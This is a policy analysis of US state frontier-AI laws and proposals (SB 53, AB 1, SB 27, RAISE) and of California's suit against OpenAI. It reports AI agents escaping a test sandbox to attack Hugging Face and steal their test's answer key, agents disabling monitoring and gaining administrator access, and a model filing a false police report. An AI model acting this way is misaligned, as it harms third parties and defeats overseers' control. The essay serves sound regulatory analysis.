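As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, the new financial services office in New York, and the emergency management and homeland security agency in Illinois.

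Companies below the revenue line that train a model above 10^26 operations also have a few duties, such as publishing a basic transparency report and reporting serious incidents. But in New York and Illinois, the penalty clauses for violating these duties cover only large frontier developers. A well-funded startup with little revenue could ignore the reporting deadline without facing a fine under either act.

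The definition of a reportable incident also leaves a gap. If a company loses control of a model, the New York and Illinois laws require a report only if the loss causes death, bodily injury, or catastrophic harm, or if the model has deceived its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. These laws would probably not require a report if an AI agent escaped a test and broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone or deceiving its developer.

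### One developer and two models

Imagine a company with $2 billion in revenue last year that has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. It operates in all three states and plans to release the model in June 2028, when every provision will be in force. It is a large frontier developer under all three laws, and its duties before release are these:

- **In California**, it must have a published framework and follow it, including whatever steps the framework sets for deciding on a release. By release day it must publish a transparency report that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. If it has assessed the risks of using the model internally, it must also send the state summaries on the regular schedule.
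- **In New York**, it must do all of this with a more detailed framework, and must already have filed its disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs.
- **In Illinois**, it must meet the same publication duties as in California, file a yearly disclosure statement, pay a fee and hire an auditor. The audit is annual and has no link to any particular release, so the auditor's report may arrive months after the public starts using the model.

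The company needs no permit and does not have to pass any test. If its assessment shows that the model substantially helps someone planning a cyberattack, the company must summarize that result in its report, though New York and Illinois allow redactions needed to protect public safety or trade secrets. It may still release the model if its framework requires only that managers consider the safeguards adequate, and they do. Under the original RAISE Act, New York's attorney general could have asked a court to block the release on the ground that the remaining risk was unreasonable.

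A first violation would cost this company at most 0.05% of its revenue. New York's original maximum penalty for a repeat violation, $30 million, would have been 1.5%.

Now suppose the company trained the model with 8 × 10^25 operations and has never started training a larger one. It is then not a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. It needs no framework, transparency report, disclosure statement or auditor. It does not have to report incidents or internal risks to any of the three states, and the special protections for employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk do not apply. General law still applies, including Illinois's ordinary whistleblower statute.

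The laws would apply to the company again if it used another 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune the same model or to train it with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. That would bring the total to 1.1 × 10^26. If the company had a second, larger model, it would also be a frontier developer again, but its framework and transparency reports would have to cover only the larger model.

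### The weakness of the 10^26 line

Some of the most capable models in the world fall below this threshold and are exempt. In an article Anthropic published on December 4, 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said these include some models that advanced the frontier, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported.

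The figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the initial stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that cites McCandlish's clarification. The statutes also count this later training, so the models appear to fall outside them.

Other developers' flagships are well above the line. Our World in Data gives an estimate of about 9.4 × 10^26 operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest in its database. About half of the notable models there have no figure, including many of the newest leading ones. The threshold therefore divides frontier models by how efficiently their developers trained them, which is a poor measure of how dangerous they are. It also depends on a number that companies usually keep secret.

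McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research. If so, the models that fall below a fixed threshold will be more powerful each year. He also said that the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because of the 10^26 threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which would cover the 8 × 10^25 model in the example above. Anthropic expects the change to affect it more than most competitors because it believes it trains more efficiently. This makes the recommendation more credible than one that would mainly burden rivals.

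Lowering the threshold would help for a while, but more efficient training would eventually make the new one ineffective too. A threshold based on ability might last longer, though a good measure of ability is hard to find. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses an OpenAI proposal to pace development by "pretraining loss", which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Models learn much of their skill at coding and science later, through reinforcement learning, so a limit based on pretraining loss alone would miss those gains.

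States could have written a more durable threshold, and California and New York nearly did. SB 1047 would have required a California agency to update the bill's computing thresholds every year from 2027, subject to approval by an expert board. New York's clause on distilled models would have covered some smaller models that get their abilities from larger ones. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it acknowledged in the findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

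### Why the stricter duties disappeared

The evidence points to political choice as the reason the bans failed. Legislators in both states voted to ban unreasonably dangerous models, and their governors intervened to remove the bans. Newsom had the clearest opportunity to say that California lacked the power to act, but he asserted that the state had a role. He later signed a law with the same computing threshold, which suggests that he objected mainly to how much the first bill demanded.

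Hochul's motives are harder to establish. She signed the RAISE Act in the same month that President Trump signed his order against state AI laws, and she may have seen matching California's law as a way to avoid a fight with both Washington and the industry. If so, legal risk influenced the result. But giving up a provision to avoid a lawsuit would still have been her choice, because no court had ruled the provision invalid.

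The duties that survived are further evidence against the legal version of premise 2, that states lack the power to do more. New York and Illinois have followed California in penalizing developers that depart from their own plans for internal use. New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing a frontier model in the state until they have registered. If the Constitution kept states out of AI development altogether, these provisions would be invalid too. The existing laws would fit a narrower constitutional limit that allowed light duties and ruled out heavy ones, but neither governor's action established such a limit.

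No judge has ruled on whether a state can require developers to take reasonable care in training a model, or ban the use of a model that poses an unreasonable risk, because governors removed these stricter duties before a court could review them. SB 1047 provided that it would not apply where federal law preempted it. Illinois made a similar exception, and also lets developers comply by meeting a designated federal standard if that standard is at least as strict on incident reporting and audits.

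## California's December 2026 bills to control AI development

On December 7, 2026, the first day of a new legislative session, California lawmakers introduced bills that would revive several duties from SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, and add powers that bill did not include. AB 1 would place state-assigned evaluators inside large AI companies and let a state office suspend a model's training. SB 27 would let the same office limit how much computing power the biggest developers devote to building better AI, and SB 11 would impose a moratorium.

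Legislators may still rewrite or reject these bills, so the bills cannot refute premise 1, which concerns what states have done so far. They do count against premise 2, which holds that states stop at disclosure because they have to. Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring AB 1 and SB 27, which in California means promoting a bill that a legislator has introduced. His office would have to defend both in court if they passed, so his sponsorship is some evidence that he considers them defensible. It is not strong evidence, because an elected official can gain from backing a popular bill even if it later fails in court.

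### The state's November report

Newsom began to change course three months earlier. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes a September executive order that revived parts of the vetoed bill, amid alarm over AI systems that had gone rogue. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The experts included Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on designing regulatory systems for AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

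The official summary, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists these main recommendations:

- The state should set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.
- Companies should report more safety incidents and have verified plans for shutting down their models. The state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
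- The state should have the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

The first recommendation would fix the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which is that the outside auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework. Under the California proposal, the auditor would check the company against a minimum standard set by the state. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes third-party auditing of frontier AI, specifically praised this combination of outside audits and a state minimum in *What they are saying* (2026), the Governor of California's collection of supportive reactions.

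California has already enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organizations to assess the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In his order, Newsom told agencies to speed up work on both. The report left some hard questions about the verifiers to the legislature, including who selects and pays them, as Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, noted. Those choices matter because a verifier that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

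The recommendation on recursive self-improvement also needs a workable definition of the term. The governor's office describes recursive self-improvement as a model being able to design its own successor "without human input". A company whose AI agents did nearly all of the research while a few employees approved the results could argue that it did not meet that description. A cap written in those words would therefore be easy to avoid, and the limit in SB 27 is broader.

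Newsom released the report in Washington. He asked Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). He leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, would have to sign any new law.

### AB 1, the ASSURE Act

AB 1 would amend and rename SB 53. Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly, is a co-author, so the bill starts with the support of the chamber's leader. Mowshowitz expects something close to it to pass once its authors fix some technical problems. The main changes are these:

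| | SB 53, in force | AB 1, proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute that makes a model "frontier" | More than 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
| Recursive self-improvement | Not named as a catastrophic risk | Treated as a catastrophic risk |
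| Risk assessment | As the company's framework provides | Required before internal use and before release |
| Outside check | None | State-assigned embedded evaluators at large developers |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at imminent risk |
| Power to stop | None | Emergency orders from the Office of Emergency Services |

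The lower threshold, which Anthropic also recommends for large developers, would cover the model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations that is exempt from all three current state laws. A startup that spends $150 million a year on frontier research but has no revenue avoids SB 53's heavier duties. Under AB 1's spending test, it would be a large developer. AVERI had endorsed this test when the November report proposed it, and it makes sense for rules about development, because a company can build a dangerous model long before it has any revenue.

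SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only certain kinds of incident. The analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists them: a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades control.

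Recursive self-improvement fits this list poorly because it could run for months without hurting anyone and still end with a system that nobody can control. By naming it as a catastrophic risk, AB 1 would make developers consider it before any incident. A developer would also have to make its first assessment of a new model before using thousands of copies to write training code for the next one.

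How strict this duty is depends on what the company must do with the result. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, summarizes it as a duty to assess models for catastrophic risk, while Newsweek describes a duty to "assess and address" severe threats. If developers only have to assess, the rule resembles a disclosure requirement, and the state would need its emergency powers to stop a company that went ahead despite the risks it found. A duty to address the risk would come closer to SB 1047, which would have barred a developer from using a model while an unreasonable risk remained.

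Under AB 1, the state would assign embedded evaluators to large developers, whereas an Illinois developer will hire its own auditor. This addresses one of Bullock's questions, since a company cannot choose a sympathetic evaluator if the state makes the assignment.

Continuing access would also let outsiders find problems sooner. If a developer cut short a safety test in April to meet a release date, an evaluator inside the company could notice it that month, while an annual auditor might not discover it until November, after millions of people had used the model. But bank examiners who spend years at one bank can come to see things as its managers do, and evaluators who work beside a developer's engineers every day could likewise adopt the developer's view unless the state rotated them.

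**Incident reports.** Bauer-Kahan argues that it is unclear whether any incident in the past year, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, met SB 53's threshold for reporting. The public therefore knows about recent losses of control largely because companies chose to disclose them. AB 1 would widen the definition to cover such incidents and shorten the deadlines. Speed matters more here than under most reporting laws because an escaped AI agent can copy itself or attack more systems within hours. Reports filed within 24 hours will often be wrong or incomplete, so the office receiving them would have to expect corrections.

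SB 53 already requires incident reports to go to California's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters, but it gives the office no power to stop anything. AB 1 would let the office issue orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a developer disclose information about one. Newsweek reports that an order could suspend a model's training, use or release.

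Under the bills, if an AI agent broke out of a test on a Monday morning and began attacking other companies' servers, the developer would have to report it by Tuesday morning. The office could then demand the agent's activity records and order the developer to suspend the model. Under current law the attorney general could sue, as Bonta has sued OpenAI, but a lawsuit would be a slow way to contain the attack.

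This is the clearest example in AB 1 of a binding safety rule. A developer that had published everything and followed its own framework would still have to obey the order. The order could also cost a company far more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, because a company earns nothing from a model it may not use or release. A mistaken order would be expensive for the same reason, so companies will want a quick way to challenge one before a judge. The bill would also set up a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center, but it is unclear whether the state could find people able to make such decisions well.

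### SB 27 and limits on computing

State Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would give the state ways to slow AI development as a whole, while AB 1 focuses on whether a particular model is dangerous. *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* gives the aim of SB 27 as making sure that AI safety "keeps pace with innovation".

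According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill's pacing rules would apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning one that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the last 12 months, including computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. A startup spending $150 million a year would thus face AB 1's heaviest duties but none of SB 27's pacing rules. SB 27 targets the five fastest-moving labs, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Lifland and colleagues favor the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, the Secure AI Project.

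The bill would first require developers to publish monthly reports showing how they divide their computing among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Independent evaluators would verify the figures. On its own, this would be an unusually revealing disclosure rule, because no current state law requires companies to tell the public how much of their computing goes into making AI more capable.

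The Office of Emergency Services could then limit the share that goes to research and development, require a minimum share for risk mitigation, and delay the use of new models to automate AI research. Focal News reports that the office would adjust the caps every quarter. Mowshowitz adds that the bill could lead to outright speed limits and even absolute limits on capabilities.

#### How a proportional cap works

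The following numbers are invented. A developer has 100 units of computing and uses 60 for research and development. The state caps research and development at 50% of computing and requires at least 10% for risk mitigation. A year later the developer has twice as many chips.

| | Research and development | Risk mitigation | Customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the limits | 60 | 5 | 35 | 100 |
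| Under the limits | 50 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| A year later | 100 | 20 | 80 | 200 |

At first the cap cuts research computing by a sixth, but a year later the developer is legally using twice as much as the cap first allowed. To hold research at 50 units, the office would have to lower the cap to 25%. A fixed percentage slows growth once and then lets research expand along with the company's total computing. The office's power to revise the cap could let it slow research over the long term, so the effect of SB 27 would depend heavily on how the office used that power.

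A proportional cap also affects companies unequally. Suppose a second developer has only 40 units and spends 30 of them on research because it has few customers. The same 50% cap would cut its research to 20 units, a reduction of a third. The first developer's large customer business would protect much of its research. Either company could regain research computing by buying more chips and using them to serve more customers, so a law meant to slow AI development would encourage companies to expand their computing.

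The cap has an advantage over thresholds based on the size of one training run. As Lifland and colleagues describe it, the cap covers training, experiments and the running of AI agents for research. Developers find more efficient training methods largely by running experiments, so the cap would slow that work, while a threshold for individual models would not.

But somebody has to decide what counts as research. When engineers test whether a new model can break into computer networks, they may be measuring a danger or looking for ways to make the model a better programmer, and the same chips may serve both purposes. A company facing a cap on research and a minimum for risk mitigation would have an incentive to label doubtful work "risk mitigation". Independent verifiers could catch crude relabeling, but they would need detailed rules for mixed cases. The cap also does not measure danger directly,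 because two developers could spend the same share on research while one took far greater risks with what it built.

#### The delay on internal use

The other pacing rule in SB 27 is a waiting period that begins when a developer last changes a frontier model's weights. Lifland and colleagues explain that during this period the developer could train the model further, evaluate it, serve it to customers, or run it for safety and security, but could not use it internally to automate frontier AI research.

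Under a hypothetical 60-day delay, a model whose weights last changed on March 1 could not help build its successor until the end of April. Customers might be able to use it before the developer's own research teams. Each change to the weights would restart the delay, so a company that updated a model every few weeks could not use it for this purpose unless it left one version unchanged for the full 60 days.

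The delay directly targets the feedback loop in recursive self-improvement. It would also give evaluators time to study a model before it starts doing research. The delay applies to automated research whether or not people supervise it, so no one would have to prove that a model can design its successor without human input.

#### The April start date

Lifland and colleagues report that both pacing rules would take effect on April 1, 2027. That is less than four months after Becker introduced the bill and three months after the session begins in earnest on January 4. An ordinary California statute takes effect on January 1 of the following year, and a bill needs two-thirds of each house to take effect immediately. That is 54 votes in the 80-seat Assembly, where SB 1047 passed with 48.

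The April date would therefore normally require much more support than SB 1047 had. In November, AVERI had urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers, arguing that frontier AI development would continue regardless of the legislative calendar.

### The moratorium and the other bills

Mowshowitz describes SB 11 as an outright moratorium. It is probably the temporary moratorium on self-improving AI that KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) lists as part of a package. The package also aims for stronger human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. Mowshowitz believes SB 13 would build on AB 1.

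Under a moratorium, the state would not have to choose a percentage or revise it every quarter, as it would under SB 27. But a moratorium would need an even clearer definition of the banned activity. Developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, and a ban on "self-improving" AI could cover nearly all of that work or almost none of it, depending on the definition.

California legislators introduced more than a dozen AI bills on one day in December 2026, according to Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026). One would make developers criminally liable if their models escape human control. The threat of prosecution could influence how companies build and test their models, even if no official inspects those models.

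### Who supports the bills

Bonta, the Secure AI Project and Encode AI, another advocacy group, sponsor both AB 1 and SB 27. Some employees of the companies that the bills would regulate also publicly support them. Mowshowitz lists Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind among those who welcomed the bills, which Nanda called urgent. These are the views of individual employees, and Nanda only hoped that Google would support the bills. Still, their support is a marked change from 2024, when the technology industry worked to defeat SB 1047.

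Microsoft has taken a position close to this one but has not endorsed the bills. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, wrote that governments will need to define "the safe frontier for AI development in law" in 2027, according to Newsweek. In a white paper, Microsoft calls for legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research. A federal statute could satisfy both requests, so a company can agree with much of what California proposes and still prefer that Congress enact it.

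The supporters' main argument is about competition. White reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke beside Becker and Bonta at the announcement, said that basic safety practices exist but that companies "are not willing to risk falling behind" by adopting them. If Adler is right, developers that would gladly slow down together will not do so alone, and a rule that binds all the leading companies would let them slow down without falling behind. But a serious competitor that California could not regulate would leave the others under the same pressure as before.

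Lifland and colleagues hope SB 27 will slow AI development, leaving more time for safety research. They see the bill as a step toward a more durable slowdown.

Mowshowitz argues that regulation is urgent because he thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, says that it might fully begin in 2027. On that timetable, waiting for Congress would mean not regulating before the critical period, so Mowshowitz dismisses calls to wait. He concedes that California might implement SB 27 poorly or too aggressively, but thinks the state now has to take that risk. The strength of his argument depends on the forecast. If recursive self-improvement is ten years away, Congress has time to act and legislators have time to find a better measure than shares of computing.

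### The case against

People who favor regulation disagree about SB 27's method. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon thinks AB 1 seems good and supports parts of SB 27, but worries about its use of fractional compute caps. The invented example above suggests that a supporter of the bill's aims might object because a fractional cap can permit rapid growth in research, restrict companies with few customers the most, and reward creative accounting.

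A more basic objection is that California should not be making this decision at all. Andreessen Horowitz's objection to state rules on model development applies more to SB 27 than to any state law yet enacted. An emergency office in Sacramento would influence how quickly a national industry improves its products. Patients in Ohio who might benefit from a better medical model would have to wait longer for it, and they have no vote in California. States can usually experiment with policy because the damage from a bad experiment stays within the state, but a mistake by this office would affect the whole country. If every state could set its own cap, the strictest cap would in effect apply nationwide.

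This is a strong argument that the pace of AI development should be decided nationally. Supporters can reply that the dangers also cross state lines. An AI system that escaped from a California lab could harm people in Ohio, whose legislature has little control over the lab. As long as Congress has no rule, either one state's elected officials influence the pace or a handful of companies set it among themselves, and Ohio voters choose neither group. The objection also applies much less to AB 1's milder parts, because an incident report or an evaluator's visit does not slow an industry the way a cap on research does.

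Some critics will say instead that the rules help the largest companies by burdening their competitors. Mowshowitz anticipates this objection and answers that the restrictions fall only on frontier labs, so they put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. This answer is persuasive for SB 27's pacing rules, which exempt any company spending less than $1 billion a year, but less so for AB 1, whose heaviest duties begin at $100 million. The cost of hosting evaluators would burden a company near that threshold far more than it would burden Google.

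### What the next governor has promised

Becerra has committed to much of this program. He called the November report "a starting point that I will build on" and promised to move quickly with the legislature to enact "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting, and real shutdown authority", according to the Governor of California.

That list closely matches AB 1. It does not mention limits on computing or a cap on recursive self-improvement, although the report recommended such a cap. Becerra added that he would "calibrate further" where the evidence warranted it, which leaves him room to sign SB 27 but does not commit him to it. At the December announcement, Adler urged him to make Becker's bill a priority.

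The new Congress convenes on January 3, a day before California's session begins in earnest. Newsweek notes that the Great American AI Act, if Congress adopted it as drafted, might clash with some of the testing and control rules that California is considering for AI developers. Even if Becerra signed AB 1, Congress could then suspend much of it for three years.

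## Lawsuits under general state law over AI development

California can challenge the way a company tests its models without AB 1. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under two state laws that apply to every business and do not mention AI. Four days earlier, advocacy groups had used one of those laws to ask a judge to stop five companies from developing new models. Both cases are at an early stage, and no judge has decided whether any of the companies broke the law.

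### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, in an environment that should have had no internet access. Hundreds of agents got out and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to a letter from fifteen state attorneys general that the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) issued on August 3, the agents were trying to steal the answer key to their own test, and they also got into four other online services.

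OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company said it did not know it had lost control of the agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

State officials reacted within weeks, relying on existing laws. The fifteen attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They asked the company to stop all internal tests of this kind until it could show it could run them safely. Their demand concerned development but had no legal force without a court order.

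Alabama then opened an investigation under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act and subpoenaed the company's records. The state attorney general's office explained that "states have to act to protect their consumers" while balancing this against innovation (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California announced its own investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026).

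### California's unfair competition claim

In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. Attorney General Bonta filed it in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. The first of the two laws he cites, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and the state can win by proving any one of the three.

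To prove that OpenAI's conduct was **fraudulent**, the state must show that the company's statements were likely to deceive the public. Unlike an ordinary fraud plaintiff, it does not have to prove that a particular customer believed them and lost money. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised strict control and constant oversight of its experiments but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had already escaped. If internal records confirm this, it may be the easiest part of the case to prove. But a ruling on this ground would mainly govern what OpenAI tells people. It would not cover a company that had made no promises about its testing, and SB 53 has a similar weakness.

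The ban on unfair practices reaches the conduct itself, but the meaning of "unfair" is less settled. Some California courts weigh the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. Others require the state to tie the alleged unfairness to an existing legislative policy. OpenAI has a reasonable argument under the first approach, because a developer must test a model without its safeguards to learn what it could do for a criminal who got around them. But Bonta's accusation is specifically that OpenAI ran such tests on models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. A judge could accept that the tests were valuable and still find the precautions inadequate.

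The state can treat a practice as unfair competition because it is **unlawful** under some other law. That law could be SB 53 or a hacking statute, though many hacking statutes require intent, and a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack.

### Public nuisance

California law defines a nuisance broadly as something that harms health or interferes with people's use of property or enjoyment of life. It becomes a public nuisance when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The state must also show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant helped cause it. A public official can then ask a court to order the defendant to "abate" the nuisance, meaning to end it or repair its effects.

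Traditional examples of a public nuisance are a factory's fumes or a blocked road. Some courts have extended the idea to dangerous products. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was hazardous. That precedent helps explain why Bonta emphasizes what OpenAI knew. Other courts have refused to extend nuisance law this far. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product.

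The objection to product cases is partly that a manufacturer cannot end a nuisance caused by goods that other people now own. The objection is much weaker against OpenAI, because the agents were running on the company's own systems, in its own experiment, and no customer had bought or misused anything. An escape during testing looks more like fumes leaking from a factory than the sale of a harmful product.

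Florida's suit against OpenAI also includes a public nuisance claim, but PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a case about ChatGPT, a product already on the market. Boone counts at least eight state suits against the company over harm the chatbot allegedly did to its users. In those cases OpenAI can point to the user's choices. An attack that began in OpenAI's own laboratory involves no such user, so nuisance law may fit development better than release.

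Bonta's harder task is to show that the problem affects a considerable number of people, since Hugging Face is only one company. He argues that the danger extends to anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and that governments and businesses should not have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. If the judge wants evidence of actual victims, the other incidents will matter a great deal. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes* (2026) reports that the unnamed victims in the filing include schools, small businesses, a law enforcement agency and a federal agency.

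### Eighty incidents and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint. The company's public incident log lists only 28 events, Focal News reports. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

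The gap between the two numbers could support the deception claim if OpenAI gave the public the impression that its log was complete. But the gap does not prove that OpenAI hid 52 attacks, because the log may leave out cases in which an agent escaped its limits without leaving the company's network. In one such case, the complaint says, agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. The law also may not have required OpenAI to publish the rest, since SB 53 makes only a narrow set of incidents reportable and AB 1's wider duty is still a proposal.

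OpenAI has not denied that the Hugging Face attack happened. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognizing when agents depart from their instructions. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, which contradicts Bonta's account of the subpoenas.

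The point about other labs has some support. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them. This might persuade a judge that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors, but it would not show that the precautions were adequate. It also suggests that an order against one company would leave much of the problem in place.

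### Why the case is not an SB 53 case

The complaint's caption lists the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53, as the laws California is suing under. The state could still include breaches of SB 53 among the violations it cites to support its unfair competition claim, but it did not need SB 53 to sue.

The most likely explanation is that the older, general laws offer the state more than SB 53 does. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack, and the internal policies that Bonta says the company broke may not have been part of its published framework. Even if the state clearly won under SB 53, the fine would be at most $1 million per violation. Under the general laws, a judge can order the company to change how it works.

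### What a judge could order

Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up any profits from the conduct he calls risky. Focal News reports the changes would include stronger oversight of agent testing and fuller disclosure of incidents.

The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, OpenAI would owe at most $200,000, a trivial sum for a company of its size. If it counted one violation for each customer who received a misleading promise, a million customers would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion. Courts have some freedom in how they count. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250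 per violation. The deception claim could therefore bring far larger penalties than the claim about unsafe testing, even though the testing caused the attack.

The injunction matters more for the question of who can regulate development. Suppose the judge ordered OpenAI to run its cyberattack tests only on machines with no outside connection, to have staff watch the agents at all times, and to report every escape to the state within a day. If OpenAI then ran a test without supervision, the court could hold it in contempt, regardless of what it had disclosed. The order would be a binding safety rule on AI development, imposed by a state without relying on an AI statute. Bonta has asked for an injunction but has not won one, so the case does not yet prove that general state law can be used to regulate development this way.

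### The suit to halt development

The advocacy groups want a much broader order. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that they have asked the San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. The four plaintiffs, all nonprofits, are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their only claim is under the Unfair Competition Law. They argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. These allegations closely resemble the legal definition of a nuisance.

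Much of the plaintiffs' evidence comes from the defendants. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs add recent cases of AI agents acting on their own, including an Anthropic model that sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

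Standing is the first obstacle. The attorney general can sue on the public's behalf, but since a 2004 ballot measure, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property because of the practice. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from the companies' models. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) supports this theory. In that case, the state's Supreme Court held that staff time an organization spends countering a practice that threatens its existing mission can count as such a loss, as long as the time is not spent on the lawsuit itself. The companies will probably argue that these groups chose to campaign about AI and cannot trace their costs to each of the five defendants.

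The plaintiffs also face the problem that the worst harm has not happened. A court can issue an injunction to prevent future harm only if it has good reason to think the harm is likely. Amodei's estimate, though striking from a chief executive in the industry, is weak evidence that any particular model will cause a disaster. The recent break-ins are much firmer evidence, but they support a narrower remedy, such as better containment during tests. To justify a complete halt, the groups would have to persuade a judge that no lesser order would protect the public. They come close to arguing this when they write that the companies do not understand their systems well enough to control them.

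Even a judge who found that persuasive might hesitate, because California courts can decline to hear an unfair competition case that would require them to settle complex questions of economic policy. Whether five of the world's largest AI developers may build new models is clearly such a question. The order would have roughly the effect of a moratorium, without a vote by any legislature. The suit is therefore much less likely to succeed than Bonta's.

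### Lawsuits as a substitute for regulation

Lawsuits under general state law are slow. Nearly four months passed between OpenAI's announcement and California's suit, and in that time, Boone reports, the company found that agents it was using internally could disable monitoring. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction before trial, but only after weighing the state's chance of winning and the harm to each side. A full case can take far longer; local governments brought the lead paint case in 2000 and settled it in 2019. If Woodside and others are right that recursive self-improvement could fully begin in 2027, a final judgment would probably come too late to affect it.

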